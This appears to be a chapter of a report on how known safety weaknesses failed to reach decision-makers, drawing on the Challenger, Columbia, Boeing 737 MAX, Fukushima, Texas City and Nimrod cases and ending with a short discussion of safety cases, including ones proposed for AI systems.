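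When Thiokol came back on the line and read out its new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's staff had not heard the argument in Utah because Thiokol had muted the line. Just before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might make NASA lose some booster parts, and did not mention the seals. At 5 am they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. Lucas also learned that some people at Thiokol had first wanted to wait until the temperature reached 53°F, but he was outside the reporting chain and told nobody above him. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director testified that they had not known of the objection. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F and broke apart 73 seconds later.

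### How good was the engineers' evidence?

That night, the managers discussed a plot of the flights with damaged field joints. It showed damage at both ends of the temperature range, so cold seemed to make no difference. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley re-examined the data in a 1989 paper, whose introduction Cherry reprinted in *Challenger*. The plot left out the undamaged flights because people thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature, but nearly all of them were warm. According to the Rogers Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

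The boosters from one of those twenty flights were lost at sea, which leaves 23 flights in total, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the dividing line between colder and warmer flights was chosen after looking at the results.

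Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve of the form log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bT, where p is the probability that heat damages a joint's O-ring and T is the temperature. They then estimated how likely the damage was to become a catastrophic failure, which gave an overall probability of catastrophic failure of at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Even if 13% were correct, it would not have met the standard Lund felt he was facing, because it means the boosters would probably have worked.

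Managers considered the shuttle as a whole much safer than engineers did. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the main engines' chance of failure. Those at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000 and those at Marshall at 1 in 300, while an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100.

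The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not show whether the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 successes was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, at the higher risk and almost 100% at the lower one. Managers could have learned more from the burned rings, but they found those reassuring too. After a ring eroded by a third of the depth at which it would fail, officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was not designed to crack, so it has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

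Some of the overconfidence came from a distrust of statistics. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

### Bad communication or a shared mistake?

The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. It blamed Marshall's habit of keeping problems to itself and said that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer.

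The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that they and the engineers had gradually come to share a mistaken idea of what was safe. She called this repeating process normalisation of deviance. Engineers found something unexpected, such as a burned ring, and formally treated it as a possible danger. They ran tests and calculations, found a margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Once the shuttle had flown and come back, the next burned ring fell within past experience, and accepting a slightly worse one meant widening the limit only a little.

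Engineers were part of this cycle. Boisjoly told the Commission that one test result had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had". He objected to the cold launch because it went outside that range, although the range included flights with burned rings.

Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, explains why outsiders didn't correct the mistake. Specialists did the work, and each review level saw a shorter version of it. Once Marshall had decided that erosion was no longer an anomaly, it had no anomaly reports to send to Aldrich. Marshall also arranged the funding for testing new joints directly with Washington, so Aldrich didn't see that either. Mulloy defended his silence on the last night by saying that the launch broke no written criterion and that Thiokol had settled the matter at Level III.

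If Vaughan is right, telling the people at the top might not have helped, because they would have received the same reassuring history. The August briefing supports her, since headquarters heard about the weak seal and let flights continue. Lucas and the launch director, however, said they would have objected if they had known what the Commission had since learned. But they said so after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

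Her critics think she lets the managers off too lightly. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work, put the main blame on years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors. Others emphasise the launch schedule. Feynman thought NASA relaxed its original safety criteria because engineers could not work fast enough to meet them on time. He found the same drift in the main engines, where a rule against cracked turbine blades became a rule against broken ones. But the drift can't have been inevitable at NASA, because he did not find it in the flight software, where a separate group tested each change as a sceptical customer would.

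Vaughan treated the schedule as part of a culture in which people took deadlines and tight budgets for granted. Her account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 well, when engineers and managers accepted one burned ring after another over many meetings, but it explains the half-hour in Utah less well. Mason said the managers had weighed a test in which a badly cut ring still sealed, but they had no new data about the cold, and their customer was plainly unhappy. Reinartz's own deputy had also suggested telling Aldrich, so at least one person inside the same culture saw that Level II should know.

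### Columbia, 2003

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements allowed nothing to fall off and hit the shuttle, but foam did so from the first flight onwards, and repair crews came to treat the dents as routine maintenance. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls in her essay *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts were already worried about the heat-shield tiles in 1988. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from near the front of the tank hit a booster. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, and the next shuttle flew before anyone had corrected the problem.

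According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), another piece of foam came off the same area of the external tank about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but the film did not show what it had done to the wing. They made three separate requests, all through informal channels, for pictures of the wing from orbit, which the Defense Department might have been able to provide. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who needed the pictures but did not hear from the engineers assessing the damage, and she called off the request to the military on 22 January.

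Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped to lead that assessment, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. His team needed pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, but managers would not ask for pictures until the need was proven. The Board noted that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Lund had felt he must in 1986.

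The team fell back on Crater, an equation for how deeply debris cuts into the tiles, and it predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had usually overestimated damage, although it had done so with much smaller debris. On 24 January they reported that they expected no threat to the crew but that some uncertainty remained. Ham's team then heard a short spoken summary, without the engineers' charts, and concluded that the foam was not a safety issue for this flight. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

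### Tufte's slide

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, analysed one of the team's slides, and the Board printed a version of his analysis in its report. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A low-level bullet near the bottom gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests. The foam was therefore 640 times larger than anything in the test data, so the tests gave little support for the reassuring title. Tufte also complained that the slide used "significant" and "significantly" five times with quite different meanings. The Board agreed that a senior manager could easily read such a slide without realising that lives were at stake.

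Jean-luc Doumont, who teaches technical communication, replied in 2005 that slides are meant to support a talk and that Tufte had judged them as documents. That is a fair defence of slides in general, but this one would have been a poor guide for a speaker too. A stronger objection to blaming PowerPoint for the disaster is that Ham had turned down the pictures two days before the engineers presented the slide, and her team then made its decision without seeing the slide. The slide's author may also have believed its title, in which case the layout reflected a mistaken judgement that a well-written report might have repeated.

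Tufte had earlier criticised Thiokol's charts in a similar way. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that he had misunderstood the engineers' argument and confused air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. A better chart might still have helped at Thiokol, but Lund's recommendation was clear, and Marshall's managers rejected it because it did not convince them.

### Where the route broke

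Measured against the seven steps from discovery to disclosure, the two cases look like this:

| Step | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Worked: tests and flights exposed the weak joint | Half worked: film showed the strike, but nobody saw the damage |
| Recording | Failed: the tracking system listed the problem as closed | Failed: managers did not log the October strike as an anomaly |
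| Assessment of severity | Failed: the plot left out undamaged flights | Failed: engineers used Crater far outside its test data |
| Escalation | Failed: the objection stopped at Level III | Failed: the requests for pictures and most of the doubts stopped below Ham's team |
| Comprehension | Failed in August 1985, when headquarters heard the history and kept flying | Failed: managers took a guess for a finding |
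| Decision | Failed: Moore and Aldrich approved a risk they had not heard about | Failed: managers treated possible wing damage as a repair job for later |
| Disclosure outside | Failed: the official estimate was 1 in 100,000 | Failed: controllers told the crew there was no cause for concern |

The most harmful failure in the Challenger case was in escalation, because the engineers' clear recommendation to delay the launch never reached the people who could have acted on it. Columbia's engineers had no such recommendation to pass on, only a doubt that they needed pictures to resolve, so NASA's early refusal to obtain pictures undermined every later step. The Board thought a rescue by another shuttle might have been possible, though risky, if NASA had recognised the damage soon enough.

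Between the accidents, NASA redesigned the booster joint, which did not fail again, and set up a safety office at headquarters. After Challenger, Boisjoly complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had adequately rethought how it judged risk, and the Columbia accident confirmed his concern. The Board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. NASA was still treating past survival as evidence of safety, and it had a new deadline of February 2004 for launching a space station component. The Board described all this as an echo of Challenger and used Vaughan's ideas to explain it. This isn't independent support for her theory, because she had joined the Board's staff and helped write the chapter.

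## Why did boards and regulators not hear of known weaknesses?

NASA both ran the shuttle and judged whether it was safe to fly. Most companies that build or run dangerous things, however, answer to a board of directors, which oversees the managers on behalf of the shareholders, and to a regulator, which can refuse permission. Boards and regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, people inside each company knew about serious weaknesses. Boeing employees withheld what they knew from a regulator. An executive at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) sent a worrying estimate for further study. BP's leaders relied on a number that could not have shown them the danger.

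### What Boeing told the FAA

The 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made the nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn. Airline pilots would not normally make that turn, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify a plane that handled badly in it. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

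MCAS acted on readings from only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how false readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. The same problem had occurred on the Lion Air plane the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not the switches the crew had used, so the next crew did not know about the remedy when MCAS pushed the plane's nose down more than 20 times.

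Two groups at the FAA needed to understand MCAS. One judged whether the plane was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted the Aircraft Evaluation Group to require no more than "Level B" training, which did not require a flight simulator. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), prosecutors agreed to hold back a fraud charge if Boeing met certain conditions, and Boeing accepted the agreement's statement of facts as true. The fine was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

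In June 2015, Boeing employees told the Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed turn, which was correct at the time. Boeing later widened MCAS's speed range from Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, so that it could also activate around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the airworthiness staff about the change but not the Evaluation Group, which based its provisional Level B decision in August 2016 on the old description.

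The Boeing technical pilots who dealt with the Evaluation Group seem not to have known either. On 15 November 2016, one of them was flying the MAX in a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case".

One phone call to the FAA could have corrected the mistake then, but when an FAA employee asked the pilot about the simulator session, he left out what he had seen. A week later, Boeing returned the draft training report with his request to delete a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January. The FAA published the report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, and the airlines' manuals left it out too. The Evaluation Group learned about the wider speed range only after the Lion Air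 crash.

Some FAA staff therefore had information that their colleagues in the Evaluation Group lacked, so structural secrecy can affect a regulator as well as a company. Those who had the information may not have fully understood it, though. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA was not adequately aware of MCAS and that Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents.

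People also disagree about who at Boeing was responsible. The US Department of Justice said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives of the victims objected in their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) that the agreed facts were a "limited recitation". In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted the 737's former chief technical pilot of fraud. Boeing's admission still stands, but the evidence does not fit well with the idea that two pilots acted on their own. Five days before the simulator session, one of them had written that they were under a programme directive not to create any differences from the older plane. Whoever issued that directive gave them a reason to keep quiet about differences they found.

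### When the regulator's inspectors work for the company

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve some of a new airliner's designs and test results on its behalf, under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. There is a good case for this, because the FAA has too few specialists to examine everything, and an engineer who works on a system every day is more likely to notice a weakness than an official who reads about it occasionally.

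This arrangement makes problems easier to find but harder to report. An FAA inspector who finds a problem reports it to the FAA, but an authorised representative, as the FAA calls these employees, has to decide whether to do so while working for a company that wants approval by a certain date. Under older arrangements, company engineers with delegated powers dealt more directly with the FAA, whereas Boeing's representatives worked within a company unit whose managers came between them and the regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives reported undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained about it.

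The committee's staff found that several representatives had known about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot described the outcome as "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The test gave a reason to doubt that assumption, although one pilot's slow response does not show how often airline crews would be slow. Boeing did not report the result to the FAA.

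Another weakness, which looked less serious, was in an alert meant to tell pilots when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on planes whose airlines had bought an optional display, about a fifth of the fleet. Boeing engineers discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in an update due in 2020. The company kept delivering planes and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

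FAA specialists who then reviewed the missing alert also rated it a low risk, so Boeing's assessment was not absurd. But the alert and MCAS were connected. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most crews lacked the alert that would have warned them that this sensor might be wrong. Someone who assessed either weakness alone could reasonably call it minor, and an official who didn't know about both could not assess them together.

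The committee's report should be read with some caution, because the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and blamed Boeing's management and the FAA in strong terms. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the staff took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. Congress seems to have agreed, since in December 2020 it passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and gave the FAA more control over who becomes an authorised representative.

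### What the law requires directors to know

Boeing's directors may have known less about MCAS than the FAA did. The company is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under a line of cases that began with the 1996 *Caremark* ruling, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. This standard is lenient because, as Vice Chancellor Zurn explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, so even gross negligence is not enough.

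Shareholders rarely win such cases, but in September 2021 the same court allowed one against Boeing's directors to go ahead. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to the board. After the first crash, they said, the directors accepted the managers' assurances and treated the accident largely as a public-relations problem.

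At that stage, the court had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true, and it had not found that they were. The directors pointed out in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had seen only a partial record. The parties then settled without a trial. Boeing had already created a board Aerospace Safety Committee by January 2021. Under the settlement, the company received $237.5 million and agreed that managers would report regularly to the board and this committee, and that at least three directors would have experience in a relevant field, such as aviation or engineering.

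An accident soon tested the new system. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets behind the plug and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening door plugs. The workers made no record of removing the bolts, and nobody did a quality inspection before the plug was closed. The crew landed safely. Shareholders sued the directors again.

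Zurn dismissed this second case in August 2026. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Its members had read about supplier defects, debris left inside planes, missing tools, inexperienced staff and poor manufacturing records. She concluded that none of this "copious reporting" had shown them continuing violations of the law or a risk serious enough to require them to act. She also concluded that much of it was unrelated to the accident.

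Prosecutors judged the same period more harshly, deciding in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud (US Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). A federal judge later rejected the resulting plea deal and said it was unclear what Boeing had done to breach the agreement.

Under the two Delaware cases, a board that gets no safety reports may be in legal trouble, but one that gets many reports probably is not, even if they miss the important weakness. Boeing's directors knew that staff sometimes kept bad records, but that is much less specific than knowing that a particular factory could lose track of four bolts. They also could not easily tell whether a report was good news. In December 2023 they read that employees had raised fewer concerns through Speak Up, a confidential reporting programme,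 than in the previous year. That might have meant fewer problems. But the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *When concerns are blocked* that an expert panel set up by the FAA found that employees distrusted the programme's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their supervisors.

Hopkins thinks some directors would rather not know about safety problems. At an oil and gas company, he learned some disturbing things about its safety management and tried to tell a member of the board's health and safety committee. The director wanted him to speak to the company's lawyers first, and from then on the company seemed more concerned with liability than with the danger. Delaware law discourages directors from avoiding such information entirely, since they can be sued if they set up no reporting system. But it may also encourage them to keep the reports they receive general, because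 they are liable if they consciously ignore a clear warning.

Boeing also changed reporting lines below the board. Its engineers used to report to the managers of each business, who had commercial targets to meet. They now report through other engineers to a chief engineer, who answers to the chief executive. This should help with a warning like the ten-second test, because the people who pass it up can understand it and have less reason to suppress it. It would not have helped with the bolts, since no engineer knew they were missing.

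### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, the ground around the four oldest reactors was about 10 metres above sea level. In 2002, a government research body warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO, the plant's operator, calculated that such an earthquake could produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the company had prepared for one of 5.7 metres.

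In June 2008, TEPCO staff took an estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. In July, he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumptions behind it before TEPCO acted on them. In 2009, TEPCO told the regulator about a different estimate of about 9 metres, based on an earthquake in 869, and officials did not order new defences. The regulator received the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant, and the water reached about 15 metres above sea level in places. The plant lost power and cooling, and three reactors melted down.

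TEPCO has argued that the 15.7-metre figure was only a trial calculation. Experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima, and the Society was a sensible body to ask. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one the engineers had modelled, so a sea wall designed in 2008 might have been in the wrong place. These are serious points, and no organisation can afford to build something in response to every alarming calculation.

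They are better arguments for delaying a sea wall than for doing nothing in the meantime. Suppose Muto thought the government body had a 50% chance of being right, and that if it was right, a tsunami like this would strike once in 500 years. Three years of waiting would then carry a risk of about 0.5 × 3/500, or 0.3%. Someone might understandably take that risk, with a 99.7% chance that nothing would happen. But a Tokyo court later put the damage to TEPCO at about 13.3 trillion yen, so a 0.3% risk amounts to an expected loss of about 40 billion yen. Waterproof doors and a backup power supply on higher ground would have been worth considering at a fraction of that price.

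The courts have mostly sided with the executives. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two others of criminal negligence, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In a civil case brought by shareholders, the district court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in 2025. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable to evacuees, because defences built on the earlier forecast would probably not have prevented the accident.

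These rulings did not decide whether TEPCO should have told the regulator sooner. The judges had to decide whether the executives could foresee the disaster well enough to be punished or made to pay, and whether action would have prevented it. An estimate can be too uncertain to justify closing a plant and still be one the regulator ought to see. If the regulator had received this one in 2008, its experts could have joined the debate or asked for temporary protection. They might also have agreed to wait, as they did with the 9-metre estimate. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament found in 2012 that the regulator was too close to the industry it was supposed to control.

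TEPCO became less defensive that October, when its internal reform group said the company could have been better prepared. The group said managers had feared that admitting the need for new safety measures would worry the public, encourage lawsuits and lead to demands to shut the plant. If so, the doubts about the science were real but were not the only reason to prefer another study.

### The injury rate at Texas City

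On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid spurted from a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had also let the liquid rise above the range of the tower's level gauge in most start-ups over the previous five years.

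Refineries have two kinds of safety problem. Personal safety involves preventing falls, cuts and burns, which are common and usually hurt one person. Process safety involves keeping dangerous liquids and gases inside the equipment, and a failure can kill dozens. BP's leaders closely followed the rate of recorded injuries. In 2004 the Texas City refinery had the lowest rate in its history, well below the industry average, even though three people died in accidents there that year.

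BP then appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. The Chemical Safety Board reached a similar conclusion and criticised BP's board for not effectively overseeing the prevention of major accidents.

A hypothetical refinery shows why the injury rate was such a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. The refinery has 40 recorded injuries a year and a 2% annual chance of a major explosion. Its managers install better handrails and cut maintenance on the alarms. Injuries fall to 20 a year, but the chance of an explosion rises to 6%. Anyone judging safety by injuries alone would think it had doubled, even though the chance of an explosion had tripled. Several years without an explosion would not reveal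 the mistake, because the chance of five such years in a row is 90% (0.98⁵) at a 2% annual risk and still 73% (0.94⁵) at 6%.

People at Texas City had better information than the injury rate. Shortly before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed the workforce for the plant's manager reported an exceptional degree of fear that a catastrophe would happen. But workers' fear is harder to chart than an injury rate, and it is easy to dismiss as a matter of morale. Acting on it also costs more, since the remedy might be new equipment rather than reminders to use the handrail.

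BP was slow to fix the problem. In April 2010, senior staff from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The well blew out on the evening of their visit and killed 11 people.

The oil industry now has a standard for measuring process safety. Companies count leaks and earlier warning signs, such as overdue inspections and the opening of pressure-relief valves. These measures track the danger much more directly, but they can still mislead if managers' bonuses depend on them, because the easiest way to lower the count of small leaks is to stop reporting them.

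### Do boards dismiss bad news?

Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned a study from the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety agency, on whether well-run boards make companies safer. *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023) compared ten accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, Fukushima and Texas City, with a set of principles for good corporate governance. Boards and senior leaders in these cases appeared "particularly dismissive of bad news", and retaliation against the people who brought it was common.

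That does not describe the three cases here very well. Directors can dismiss bad news only if they hear it, and Boeing's board was criticised for having had no regular means of hearing about safety before the crashes. An executive made the best-documented decision at TEPCO, and he postponed dealing with the estimate more than he rejected it. BP's leaders were receiving good news that was true but irrelevant. The study does recognise, as its first theme, that divisions between departments keep information from the board. Its advice that boards should treat criticism as an opportunity is sound, but would not have been much use to Boeing directors whom nobody had told about MCAS.

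The finding seems to depend heavily on other cases. The study's largest source on boards was an inquiry into maternity care at East Kent, an English hospital trust, where board members were "angry and hurt" by criticism and tried to discredit staff surveys. Another of the ten cases was also a hospital trust, and two were the shuttle accidents at NASA, a government agency with no corporate board. The researchers admit they had to use their own judgement, because accident reports often don't make clear whether "leaders" means directors or supervisors.

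A more basic difficulty is that all ten organisations had disasters, and Turner's study of inquiry reports has the same limitation. Suppose eight of the ten boards had dismissed bad news. If only two in ten boards elsewhere do so, dismissing bad news would be a strong sign of danger. If eight in ten do, a regulator could learn nothing about a company's risk from it. The Health and Safety Executive doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but it warns that the same faults probably exist in organisations that have not had accidents, where no inquiry has looked for them. It also says that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety, but that nobody has yet shown that good governance improves it.

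Comparisons that include successful organisations would be more useful. The researchers found only seven relevant papers, and none directly answered their question. One of these, a review of research on hospitals, found some evidence that boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to make patient safety a priority and set measurable goals for it. But most of the underlying studies looked at American hospitals at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether attentive boards make hospitals safer or well-run hospitals attract attentive directors.

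Until there is better evidence, the three cases are probably a better guide to remedies than a general warning about boards. Legal duties and a second reporting channel work best against withholding. If the FAA's airworthiness staff had routinely sent the Evaluation Group copies of changes, the two pilots' silence would not have mattered. Deferral needs a deadline and someone responsible for protection in the meantime. A rule like the 60-day one for defects at American nuclear firms, extended to natural hazards, would have put TEPCO's estimate before its regulator in 2008. Neither remedy would have helped BP, where somebody had to ask what the injury rate measured. A second channel carrying the same rate would only have made the directors more confident.

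## Can a safety case show its own weaknesses to its reader?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot pipe, in a bay that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not reach. The Nimrod's safety case had listed the danger from that pipe as Hazard H73.

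### How the Nimrod's safety case was made

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the British government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary. Haddon-Cave traced the fire to design flaws that the plane's makers had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002, and he thought writing the Nimrod's had been the best opportunity to find those flaws.

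BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlapped, as hazard H73 was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not disclosed how much it had left open. The Ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The Ministry's team later reviewed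 the outstanding hazards and rated one of them, H73, "tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its part of the work and apologised.

Somebody had recorded the hazard, but nobody had properly assessed how serious it was. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, much as NASA's managers were reassured by shuttles that had come back. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have objected to the rating, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few of them knew it existed.

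### Does arguing for safety hide danger?

Besides blaming carelessness, Haddon-Cave thought safety cases tend to become self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argue that something is safe when they should be asking what could make it unsafe. An engineer who has to show that a plane is safe has a reason to cite its 30 years of flying and play down its history of fuel leaks. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has similarly objected that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is.

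A safety case that reports only passed tests can mislead its reader even if nobody lies. Suppose a flawed system has a 50% chance of passing any one test. If its engineers choose three tests in advance, the system passes all three with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. If they instead run ten tests and report only three passes, the chance of having at least three to report is about 95%, but the reader sees the same three passes.

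A safety case's length can also hide its weaknesses. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases padded to justify an invoice, in which trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. He also endorsed a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety-case expert at the University of York. In an "apologetic" safety case, the writers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why that is acceptable, so the company can avoid a redesign. In another kind, they claim to have dealt acceptably with every known hazard but refer the reader to a log in which the hazards are less neatly resolved. Auditors may miss these problems. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

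Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them. He recommended shorter ones, written in-house with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator set up after his review, reported that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid wanted to change the claim instead, so that writers would argue that "the risks are controlled" and indicate where they are not yet. A UK Ministry of Defence procedure includes a section on what to do if a safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough, so writers are at least allowed to reach that conclusion.

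A stronger remedy is to require a counter-argument, and some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, partly because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the Ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's version, which was meant to replace the safety case. That is little evidence about whether it would help to add a second document, written by people whose job is to find fault.

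Other reforms have had mixed results. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the Nimrod, and SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) focuses on topics where a group of practitioners had seen poor practice. Yet according to the Military Aviation Authority's own *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the safety cases for British military aircraft were "all too often" simply stores of evidence, with no coherent thread connecting it to the claim. If practice was the problem, it was hard to change even after 14 deaths and a scathing report. It is also hard to say how well properly written safety cases work. *Safety Cases*, a paper on that question, is still concerned with which research methods could provide the evidence.

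Haddon-Cave and Leveson are probably right about the bias, but abolishing safety cases wouldn't remove it. A company that needs permission to fly a plane will be tempted to select favorable evidence for any document it submits. A safety case at least commits the company to a claim that others can criticize. The practical problem is how to get those criticisms into the document and keep them there.

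### Keeping doubts in the document

The simplest correction is to record every defeater and what happened to it. Barrett and colleagues did this in their trial on RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use an AI agent to write the robots' software. Their table lists 18 defeaters, each with the claim it challenges, its severity and a status such as "open" or "superseded".

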